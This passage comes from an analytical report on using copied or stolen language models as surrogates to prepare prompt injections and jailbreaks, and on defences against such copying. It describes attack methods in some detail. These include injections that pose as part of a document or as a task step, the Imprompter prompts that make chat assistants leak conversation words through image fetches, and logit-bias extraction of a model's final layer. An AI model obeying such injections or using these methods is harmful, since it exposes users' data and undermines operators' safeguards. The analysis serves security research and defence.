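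Almost no injections transferred to the closed models, but this isn't entirely because those models differ from Qwen3-4B. Even a direct search on GPT-5 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The study also used only one surrogate, and Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that searching on several at once might improve transfer. They give transfer rates only for injections from the gradient search, which are largely gibberish. The same figures for TAP's injections, which read like ordinary text, would have been useful.

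The TAP injections that worked on each model suggest why a weak surrogate is poor preparation for attacking a stronger model. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that claimed authority and told it to drop its task, while GPT-5 mostly ignored such commands. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like an ordinary part of the document it was reading, or presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. GPT-5 also often asked a question before acting, which stopped the attack. An attacker who practises on Qwen3-4B has little reason to develop subtler injections, because crude commands already work.

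Researchers have seen the same pattern with injections written by people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), report on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Injections that worked on the most robust models transferred broadly, at rates of 44 to 81 per cent, but those that worked on vulnerable models rarely succeeded against more robust ones. According to Hofer and colleagues, the competition produced 95 successful attacks on Qwen that failed on every closed model.

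*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. On average, 82.5 per cent of the tasks hijacked on GPT-5 were also hijacked on the other models. Figures like this partly measure how weak the other models are. A target that followed 80 per cent of all injections would show 80 per cent transfer even from a model it had nothing in common with. This explanation fits the competition less well, because no more than 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against any model there, though the successful injections were probably also better than the average attempt.

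A good surrogate should therefore resist injections at least as well as the target does. A stolen copy of the target meets this condition automatically. Other attackers will find it harder to meet, because they cannot download a closed model such as GPT-5 and would have to search for injections through its provider's service.

Poor transfer of attacks between models can also make it harder for defenders to compare them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker called Shade to write injections for 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade had trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing results across models. Another developer's model could score well partly because attacks learned on Claude transfer badly to it.

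### Injections that read like ordinary text

Gibberish may transfer badly because it exploits details of one model, whereas different models interpret a plain sentence in much the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, tested readable injections that a user types directly. They took injections that players had written for an online game and recorded the activations, or internal numerical states, they produced in Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained a classifier to recognise successful injections from these activations. A search made random word changes to the injections and tended to keep those that the classifier scored as more likely to succeed.

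| Injections (success in %) | Qwen2.5-7B (surrogate) | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 58.0 | 60.6 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 23.2 |
| After the search | 71.6 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 23.2 |
| From a gradient search | 58.7 | 20.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

The paper's main result is an average success rate of 49.6 per cent, but this includes the surrogate. On the other four models, the average was 44.1 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for the players' own prompts before the search. Nearly all of the apparent transfer therefore came from those prompts. The search added only 2.8 percentage points on these four models, with no gain on GPT-4o mini, compared with 13.6 points on the surrogate.

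The method looked better on two tasks that Li and colleagues had kept out of the search, where success on GPT-4o mini rose from 20.0 to 33.8 per cent. But a separate collection of human-written prompts reached 31.7 per cent on the same tasks without any search, so an attacker would have gained little by searching instead of choosing good existing prompts.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, tried to raise a product's position in a list ranked by a language model. They used gradients from Llama-3.1-8B to write a short addition to the product's description and also rewarded wording that read naturally. For cameras, the average rank (1 is the top of the list) was 3.37 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 3.32 and 3.92 on three other open models, but 5.76 on GPT-5.1.

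Xing and colleagues estimated, without measuring it, that the average rank with no injection would be 5.5, the middle of a list of ten. By that standard, the injection had no effect on GPT-5.1. They say that such text keeps "*partial* effectiveness" on closed models, which seems too generous, although they also say they don't claim to reliably compromise closed rankers. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, they added natural-sounding text with no ranking goal and got an average rank of 5.81, so the GPT-5.1 result is about what one would expect from harmless padding.

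If injections transfer between models because their wording is readable, a surrogate contributes less than one might infer from the transfer rates, since people and language models can write readable injections without one. Experiments on transfer therefore need to include the unoptimised text as a baseline, as Li and colleagues did.

### No test with a distilled copy

These studies all used public surrogates or searched on the target itself. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they distilled a target, searched the copy for prompt injections and tried them on the original. The nearest equivalent is a competition entry described in *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024). The entrants compared the target's outputs on some test prompts with those of several public models and used the most similar models as surrogates. They did not train a copy,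 and they were looking for jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

OWASP's claim that a thief could use a copied model to stage prompt injections therefore has no direct experimental support for distilled copies of language models. There is reason to expect some success, however, because distillation made jailbreaks more likely to transfer in the experiments of Angell and colleagues, and the results for the Qwen family show that injections can transfer well between related models.

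But a distilled copy might be a bad surrogate for developing prompt injections. A student trained on answers to ordinary questions has no examples of how the target treats instructions inside a document or a tool's output. To collect such examples, the attacker would have to send the target many documents with embedded instructions, which an operator could look for. Distillation can also weaken a student's refusals, as the jailbreak experiments showed. If it weakens resistance to injections too, the attacker will find crude injections that work on the student but not on a robust target.

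As with jailbreaks, a proper test would need a second copy of the student, trained on a different model's answers, as a control. Researchers would use the same simulated contexts to search for injections on both students and on an undistilled copy, then try those injections on the target in contexts not used in the search.

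## Live products and incident reports

One real-world case comes close to what OWASP describes, although the product was an email filter and the attackers were researchers. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the security company Silent Break Security copied the scoring of Proofpoint's filter and used the copy to write emails that the real filter scored favourably. They presented the work at a conference and released their code. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists both the talk and the code in its record of the case.

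The filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, technical lines that mail programs normally hide. If an email went to an address that did not exist, the customer's mail server could bounce it back to the sender with those headers included. An outsider could therefore learn how the filter scored any text by sending it to a made-up address. Pearce and Landers trained their copy on these scores, used it to work out what the filter scored favourably, and wrote malicious emails accordingly.

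The scores made the copying much easier because the attacker could see whether a small change helped, even when the verdict, spam or not spam, stayed the same. The filter also had a single narrow task, like the text classifiers that researchers have copied in the laboratory, and the attacker did not need an account.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepts that the flaw affected every version of the product but disputes how much an attacker could gain. The copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient in real time. Proofpoint adds that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, though new rules don't necessarily change the model that produces the scores. It rated the flaw's severity 3.7 out of 10.

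If Proofpoint is right, a better score did not always mean that an email got through. The public vulnerability entry states only that attackers could obtain "preferable scores" with the goal of getting emails delivered, and it gives no success rate. The summary in *ProofPoint Evasion*, PromptRiskDB's unofficial copy of MITRE's case study, makes the stronger claim that the emails went undetected. MITRE classifies the case as an exercise.

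Proofpoint's main remedy was a setting that rejects mail for nonexistent recipients before it reaches the customer's server, so that nothing bounces back. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Both changes cut off the training data for future copies but don't affect copies already trained.

### Prompts prepared on open weights

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on two live chat products, Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM. The prompts were meant to look like gibberish but make the assistant pick out words from the user's conversation, put them into a web address and fetch it, which would send the words to the address's owner. In the live tests, the fetch happened when the product tried to display an image, which could be too small for the user to see.

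The researchers did not know the exact weights behind either product, so they ran a gradient search on open models from the same families, Mistral Nemo and GLM-4-9B. They reasoned that the products' models were probably not very different. They then submitted the finished prompts through the products' websites with 98 conversations not used in the search.

| Where the prompt ran | Assistant wrote a working fetch command (%) | Extracted words that came from the conversation (%) | Leaked something significant, judged by GPT-4o (%) |
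|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (surrogate) | 90.0 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| Le Chat (target) | 84.7 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| GLM-4-9B (surrogate) | 89.6 | 77.1 | 71.0 |
| ChatGLM (target) | 99.0 | 62.5 | 59.2 |

By the last measure, the prompts succeeded about four-fifths as often on the live products as on the surrogates. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked these prompts for doing well on the surrogates. They also tried each conversation only once on the live products, and with 98 conversations, chance alone could move the results by nine or ten percentage points either way.

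The surrogates were probably very close to the targets. The researchers tested the Nemo version of Le Chat, so its weights may have been nearly or exactly the same as the ones they had downloaded. The result is therefore a better guide to attacks prepared on stolen weights than to attacks prepared on a distilled copy.

In their abstract, Fu and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 80 per cent for a related attack on personal information in Le Chat. Elsewhere, they describe this figure as the attack's precision, which is the share of extracted information that was correct. It does not measure how many users would lose data.

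The search's contribution is also unclear. Each product allowed only about 35 test conversations a day, so the researchers did not try hand-written prompts there. On Mistral Nemo, a hand-written prompt produced a working command 86 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the optimised one, but the prompt leaked significant information only 38.3 per cent of the time. On GLM-4-9B, the hand-written prompt for the image method never worked. So the search probably mattered more for ChatGLM than for Le Chat, although for both it also hid the prompt's purpose from the user.

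One account would need more than nine months to complete the 10,000 interactions in OWASP's example at 35 conversations a day. By comparison, most of the researchers' local searches finished within a day.

*AI chatbots can be tricked by hackers into stealing your data* (Cluley, 2024) reports that Mistral rated the flaw as medium severity and fixed it on 13 September 2024, and it reports no evidence of malicious use. The fix restricted the images that Le Chat could display (Willison, 2024, *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*). ChatGLM's developers replied with a general statement (Black Hat MEA, *An AI prompt that extracts personal data from chatbots*). Mistral's fix closed the route by which data left the product but did not necessarily make the model less likely to obey the prompt, so the same prompt might still work in another product that runs the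 model and has such a route open.

### Accusations about frontier models

In 2026, American developers and the US government reported copying on a much larger scale. Most of these reports are allegations by parties that hold the logs but have published little of the evidence.

In February, Google described a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

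In the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on its Claude models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic disclosed a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other firms had sometimes seen the same activity. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use.

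On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that this copying is the core of their development strategy. The advisory also describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from.

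The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The original R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 or given the wrong dates, but the list is not a reliable record of which copied models contributed to which DeepSeek models.

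On 30 September, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps they produce before an answer. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The users had exploited a bug, which OpenAI has since fixed, to recover protected reasoning in readable form.

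The July peak averaged only four prompts per user, compared with nearly 700 exchanges per account in Anthropic's February disclosure, so a per-account limit would have done little against the later campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more, citing security.

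In October, The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest systems. IBTimes UK points out that none of the three companies had publicly confirmed this and that no published logs or training data support it.

### Replies and independent evidence

Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American advisory the next day. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It also accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies have disclosed that they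 distil Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's warning of "resolute countermeasures" if the US uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of copying to build its Kimi K3 model, several experts outside the dispute also pointed to the lack of evidence, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

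Chinese documents provide the best independent evidence that such copying is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other records, and The Straits Times published its findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The records describe researchers using American models to produce training answers, and companies developing software to automate the process. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is also common outside China. The documents make it credible that such copying is common, but they don't show that a particular company ran a particular covert campaign.

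Evidence from the models themselves is weaker. In a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* treats this as corroboration. But a model could also learn such statements from chatbot conversations on the public web, without anyone deliberately copying Claude or GPT. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes later, indirect evidence from outside researchers that Kimi and Z.AI's GLM models benefited from hidden reasoning taken from American models.

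### Copying for capability and copying for attack

Even if all these accusations are true, they establish only the first half of OWASP's scenario, the copying of a model. The accusers say the motive is to build competing models more cheaply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns of a safety risk, but its concern is that someone will misuse a copy that lacks the original's safeguards, not that they will use the copy to find attacks on the original.

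When these accounts mention attacks, the attacks come before the copying. A White House memo quoted by ASIS International alleges that the campaigns used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product. In both cases, the alleged attacker used the attack to get better training data. This is the reverse of OWASP's scenario, in which the attacker uses a copy to improve attacks.

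The campaigns still matter because a company that has distilled a model for its capabilities also has a possible shadow model. They were also larger than two laboratory studies needed. Mu and colleagues raised the success of their jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 20,000 answers, and Angell and colleagues increased the transfer of attacks between open models with 52,000. The campaign Google reported was about twice as large as the 52,000, and the total Anthropic reported was about 300 times as large.

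The content of the answers may be less suitable, because examples of good code and careful reasoning would rarely include refusals or hidden instructions. A student model that learned from Claude, GPT and Gemini together would also be a less accurate copy of each. Anthropic's claim that the campaigns targeted tool use is more relevant to prompt injection, because answers involving tool use could show how the model handles text returned by a tool.

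People who didn't make the copy could also use it to prepare attacks. Moonshot releases Kimi models openly, and the American agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If that is correct, anyone who downloads Kimi K3 has a surrogate partly distilled from Claude without ever querying Claude. Vicuna similarly gave people a surrogate for GPT-3.5.

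Someone copying a model may not need to query it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), developers have bought logs of conversations that other people held with Western models through legitimate accounts. The model's operator then sees only ordinary customers, so even the copying stage can leave nothing suspicious in the operator's records.

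### Leaked weights

Language model weights have leaked as well. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from Mistral appeared on a public model-sharing site. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said it was a compressed copy of an older model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

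LLaMA was a research model without the safety training of a chat product, so it was not much of a target. But other developers built chat models on it, including Vicuna and Guanaco. Zou and colleagues used these two as surrogates to find suffixes that also worked on closed products. LLaMA's weights therefore contributed to attacks on other companies' models, although researchers could also obtain them legitimately.

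The Mistral leak was closer to OWASP's scenario because customers had been using the model. A compressed copy has slightly different weights from the original, so some attacks that depend on fine details might not have worked on the original. The leak alone does not show that anyone searched the copy for attacks.

### Why incident reports would miss these attacks

Pearce and Landers published their attack on Proofpoint, and Fu and colleagues published Imprompter, which is how both cases became public. A criminal would have no reason to publish an attack, so such a case would become public only if the victim discovered both the attack and how the attacker had prepared it.

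The second part is very difficult because the victim has only the finished input, which doesn't show where the attacker developed it. A readable injection looks the same whether its author tested it on a stolen copy, on a public model or not at all. Gibberish suggests an automated search but doesn't show which model the attacker ran it on.

Large distillation campaigns are much easier to notice than attacks prepared on copied models, since they involve thousands of accounts and up to millions of requests. Companies also have commercial and political reasons to publicise these campaigns, but they risk their reputations if they describe successful attacks on their own products. Public reports will therefore describe copying more often than attacks prepared on copies, even if both are common.

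Some made-up figures show how much silence can tell us. Suppose that operators notice 30 per cent of the attacks prepared on copies, trace one in ten of those to a copy, and publish 30 per cent of the cases they trace. Only 0.9 per cent of attacks would then become public as attacks of this kind. If *n* such attacks took place independently, the chance of seeing no report at all would be

(1 − 0.009)^*n*

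For 50 attacks, the chance of no reports is about 64 per cent. Someone who had considered 50 attacks and no attacks equally likely would, after hearing of none, still put the chance of 50 at about 39 per cent. For 500 attacks, the chance of no reports falls to about 1 per cent. On these figures, a lack of reports would be good evidence against very widespread use but poor evidence against occasional use.

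The lack of reports about copied models could also mean that attackers seldom use them. Hand-written injections and public surrogate models take less effort and already work on some products. It is hard to tell from incident reports whether attackers rarely use copies or operators fail to detect them, because an operator would see much the same thing in both cases.

If an optimised string works the first time it appears in an operator's logs, with no similar failures before it, that suggests the attacker tested it elsewhere. If the string also works unusually well on one open model and poorly on others, that model may have been the surrogate. Investigators would probably need the attacker's own files to identify a private copy.

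## Tests of defences that prevent or degrade the copy

An operator cannot see what an attacker does with a private copy, but can try to prevent the copying or make the copy worse. Most tests of such defences measure how well the copy performs tasks such as mathematics or translation. This is useful to a company worried about a cheaper competitor, but one worried about prepared attacks needs to know how far the defence reduces the success rate of attacks found on the copy when they are used on the target. The copy's task performance is a poor guide to this. Among the copied news classifiers described earlier, accuracy varied by less than two percentage points, while transfer rates ranged from about 28 to 59 per cent.

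### Stolen weights

Defences that alter a model's answers don't affect someone who has stolen its weights, because the thief doesn't need those answers. Preventing the theft is therefore the only way to deny an attacker an exact copy.

RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer's level depends on how well its precautions work against attackers of the relevant skill, so a list of those precautions doesn't show which level it has reached.

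TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was keeping proprietary technology on offline systems, blocking unapproved external network connections, and limiting which employees could work on sensitive projects.

### What an interface reveals

An attacker can sometimes recover a small part of a model's weights without breaking into the developer's systems. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the final layer of OpenAI models from the numbers that the company's interface returned with each answer.

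Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a list of *h* numbers called its hidden state. The final layer is a matrix *W* that converts these numbers into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the logits cannot vary independently. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

In a tiny model with a hidden state of (*a*, *b*) and three tokens, the rows of *W* might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are then *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Someone who saw only the logits for several prompts would notice that the third always equals the sum of the first two. They could conclude that the hidden state has two numbers, and would also know the plane on which all the logits lie. To do the same with a real model, they would collect logits for more than *h* prompts and count the independent directions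 among them. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, the size of its hidden state.

The attacker recovers *W* multiplied by some unknown *h* × *h* matrix, because different values of *W* can produce the same logits. For example, doubling the first column of *W* and halving *a* would leave every logit the same.

Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits, but some returned log probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to push other tokens into the returned list, then calculated their logits from the results. Recovering the complete final layer cost about $4 for OpenAI's small ada model and $12 for babbage. They estimated that it would cost $2,000 and $8,000 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed the hidden-state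 sizes they had found.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Carlini and colleagues say the changes resemble the defences suggested in their paper, but don't specify what each company changed. They suggest removing logit bias or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, though either would limit developers with legitimate uses for it. A milder option is to refuse requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not prevent it.

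Carlini and colleagues did not test whether the stolen layer helps an attacker prepare adversarial inputs. It probably helps little by itself. In LLaMA 7B the layer would have about 131 million parameters, or 2 per cent of the model, and an attacker also needs all the earlier layers to compute a gradient for an input. The researchers see no obvious way to extend the method to those layers.

Attackers can also use token probabilities more directly. Wang and colleagues used them to refine injections on GPT-4o itself, which made the injections far more successful. Some services have since stopped returning token probabilities, which blocks this kind of refinement. Withholding them does much less to prevent copying, because BERT copies trained on labels alone were almost as accurate as those trained on probabilities.

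### Misleading translations

Wallace and colleagues, who copied three commercial translation services, also tested a defence that returns good translations meant to be bad training data. They measured how it affected attack transfer.

When a student model trains on a translation, the gradient of its loss determines how its weights change. The defended system generates 100 alternative translations of each sentence and discards those that differ too much from its preferred one. From the rest, it picks the one whose gradient points furthest away from that of the preferred translation. The system returns this alternative unless it would hardly mislead a student, in which case it returns the preferred translation. Because the operator doesn't know the student's weights, Wallace and colleagues computed the gradients on ten saved stages of their own model.

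They set the permitted difference as a minimum BLEU score against the preferred translation. A lower minimum allows the system to choose stranger translations.

| Minimum BLEU match with the preferred translation | Similarity of copy and target (inter-system BLEU) | Attacks that transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0 |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5 |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5 |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0 |

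An attacker who can't make a good copy can still use a separately trained model, so even a perfect defence of this kind would not lower transfer to zero. Between the two models trained on separate halves of the data, the rate was 11.5 per cent. If *T* is the transfer rate without the defence, *D* the rate with it and *B* this baseline, the share of the copy's advantage that the defence removes is

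(*T* − *D*) / (*T* − *B*)

This is 11 / 26.5, or about 42 per cent, for the strictest defence in the table and about 21 per cent for the mildest. The test used 400 sentences, so the fall from 38 to 32.5 per cent could well be due to chance, but the fall to 27 per cent is probably real.

Measuring similarity alone would have made the defence look more effective than it was. With a minimum of 80 or 70, the copy's translations were less similar to the target's than those of another model trained on the same human translations, which scored 62.1. But attacks from these copies still transferred more than twice as often as attacks between the models trained on separate halves.

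The defence gives honest users slightly worse translations. In one setting, it lowered the service's own BLEU score from 34.6 to 33.8 and the copy's from 34.5 to 32.7. Some alternative translations also change the meaning a little, as when "other places in the country" became "another place in the country". The operator has to generate and evaluate 100 translations for every sentence, although it can do this in parallel.

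The test also somewhat favours the defence, because the students trained on the full set of translations unchanged. An attacker who suspected the defence could try to filter out or correct unusual translations.

### Reasoning that is hard to learn from

More recent work has focused on reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, because these are especially useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, adjust the probabilities from which the model picks each token. They aim to make the traces much less useful to a student model while preserving the original model's performance.

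Later methods have the same goal but are more efficient or more selective. One combines the target's probabilities with those of a stand-in for the student. Another changes only the few sentences of reasoning that most influence the answer. Researchers have since found that students that adapt to these defences recover considerably more mathematical ability than students trained normally, so tests that don't include adaptive students overstate the protection.

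Defences that act only on the output often do little even to protect capability. Of those tested in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), only removing the reasoning altogether substantially weakened a copy's mathematics, lowering its score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent. The copy's ability to write code was unaffected. Removing the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking it or learning from it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to the short summaries that providers often show instead, and proposes rewriting the reasoning in a way that keeps its information.

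A copy that is bad at mathematics may still be a good surrogate for preparing jailbreaks. Mu and colleagues trained their surrogate on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to everyday instructions and did not need its reasoning on hard problems. The relevant behaviour for attack transfer is how the target handles forbidden requests and instructions hidden in documents, and distorting the target's proofs doesn't necessarily distort that behaviour.

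### Protecting hidden reasoning

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning and tries to stop users from recovering it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a test in which automated attackers adapted their methods to the defences. When they tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer, they succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

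If every success yielded one trace, collecting 20,000 traces would take about 37,000 attempts at the old rate and 10 million at the new one. This is a large improvement in OpenAI's own test, though the attacks may not have included every method a determined distiller would try. The test also compared two different models, so the safeguards may not account for all of the fall in the success rate.

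Part of the earlier weakness came from how the interface stored the reasoning. OpenAI sends the reasoning to the user's software as an encrypted block, and the software sends it back with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that researchers gave a strong model's encrypted block to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote out the contents in plain text. This worked with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

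OpenAI now ties each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese report on the announcement, the interface discards the reasoning that followed a message if somebody edits that message, and older models with weaker safeguards cannot read the new models' blocks. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to look for leaks.

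OpenAI tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning helps a student model learn from it. It trained versions of the same model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained with the exact reasoning, and the other with what ordinary users see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. The version trained with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when both versions could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other version did better with less computing, according to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

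So hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection, even against the copying of capability. It may give less against attacks, because an attacker can still see the answers and tool use, and can learn from them how a model responds to a strange request or an instruction hidden in a web page. OpenAI's figures measure how often attackers recovered reasoning, not how well attacks would transfer from a student model trained without it.

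### Detecting and misleading distillers

An operator can also look for signs of copying. NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, and volumes of use that would be normal only for a large company. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for people who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

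According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards reduced the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. The company also says it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. Some distillers may have moved elsewhere, as sources cited in the same article say the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models.

These measures work best against large campaigns, but an attacker may not need a large campaign. Anthropic described a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about six per account per day. A network of that size would need fewer than four requests per account to collect the 20,000 answers that Mu and colleagues used.

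The content of such requests wouldn't necessarily reveal them either. Krishna and colleagues tested a detector for the nonsense queries they had used to copy BERT models. If the detector judged a query to be nonsense, the service would return a random answer, which is useless for training. The detector was about 99 per cent accurate on the kind of nonsense it was trained on. On real inputs with the words shuffled, its accuracy was 87.4 per cent for one task and 99.7 per cent for the other.

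They also tried a question-answering model that could reply that a question had no answer. It gave this reply to 97.2 per cent of the random-word queries, and a copy trained on the results scored only 26.6 on questions that had answers, compared with 82.1 for the target. However, an attacker could remove most of the no-answer replies from the training data.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that detection works against naive attackers but fails against more sophisticated ones, who can send real questions or design nonsense that the detector accepts. They support this mainly by pointing to known countermeasures. Their conclusion seems almost certainly right for chat models, because an attacker can find plenty of ordinary prompts. An attacker who wanted the copy to imitate the target's response to prompt injections would find it harder to look ordinary, because the training queries would have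 to include injections.

The American agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This spares most honest users the drawbacks of Wallace and colleagues' defence, but it depends on accurate detection. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest accounts. It would flag 999 honest accounts, so about 92 per cent of the accounts receiving altered answers would be honest. Their users might not notice the alterations, which would be particularly bad if they relied on the answers for medical or engineering work.

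Distillers may notice altered responses more often. The agencies say the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. A distiller with many accounts could also compare answers to the same question. The agencies recommend altering responses to reduce the benefit to competing companies, but don't discuss attacks prepared on the copy.

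### Watermarks

Krishna and colleagues also tested a watermark, which is a pattern in the target's answers that a copy will learn and the operator can later recognise. The service gave deliberately wrong answers to 0.1 per cent of queries and kept a record of them. In one task, a copy trained for the usual time reproduced 52.8 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with 2.8 per cent for a copy trained without the watermark. Longer training raised the first figure to 87.2 per cent. The watermark lowered the copy's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

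*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that uses a secret rule to choose between synonyms, or between American and British spellings, instead of making deliberate errors. With two possible forms of each word, an unrelated model should match the service's choice about half the time. A model that matched it for 20 out of 20 words would be very suspicious, since the chance of a result at least that lopsided in either direction is about one in 500,000. For translation, the spelling version lowered the service's BLEU score from 30.3 to 29.8, and one synonym version lowered it to 30.2.

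Krishna and colleagues point out that a watermark is irrelevant if the copier keeps the copy private, because the operator has to query a model to find the mark. A shadow model used to rehearse attacks is private by design. Even when the operator can query the copy, the copier may have removed the watermark by training the copy further. A watermark could still help against attacks by revealing that a publicly available model learned from the target. The operator could then look for attacks that work on that model and test them on its own system before somebody else does.

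### Evidence about transfer

The table separates the results according to what they measured.

| Defence | Reported result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Interface limits (Carlini and colleagues) | Refusing to combine two features makes extraction about 10 times as expensive | Cost of copying one layer |
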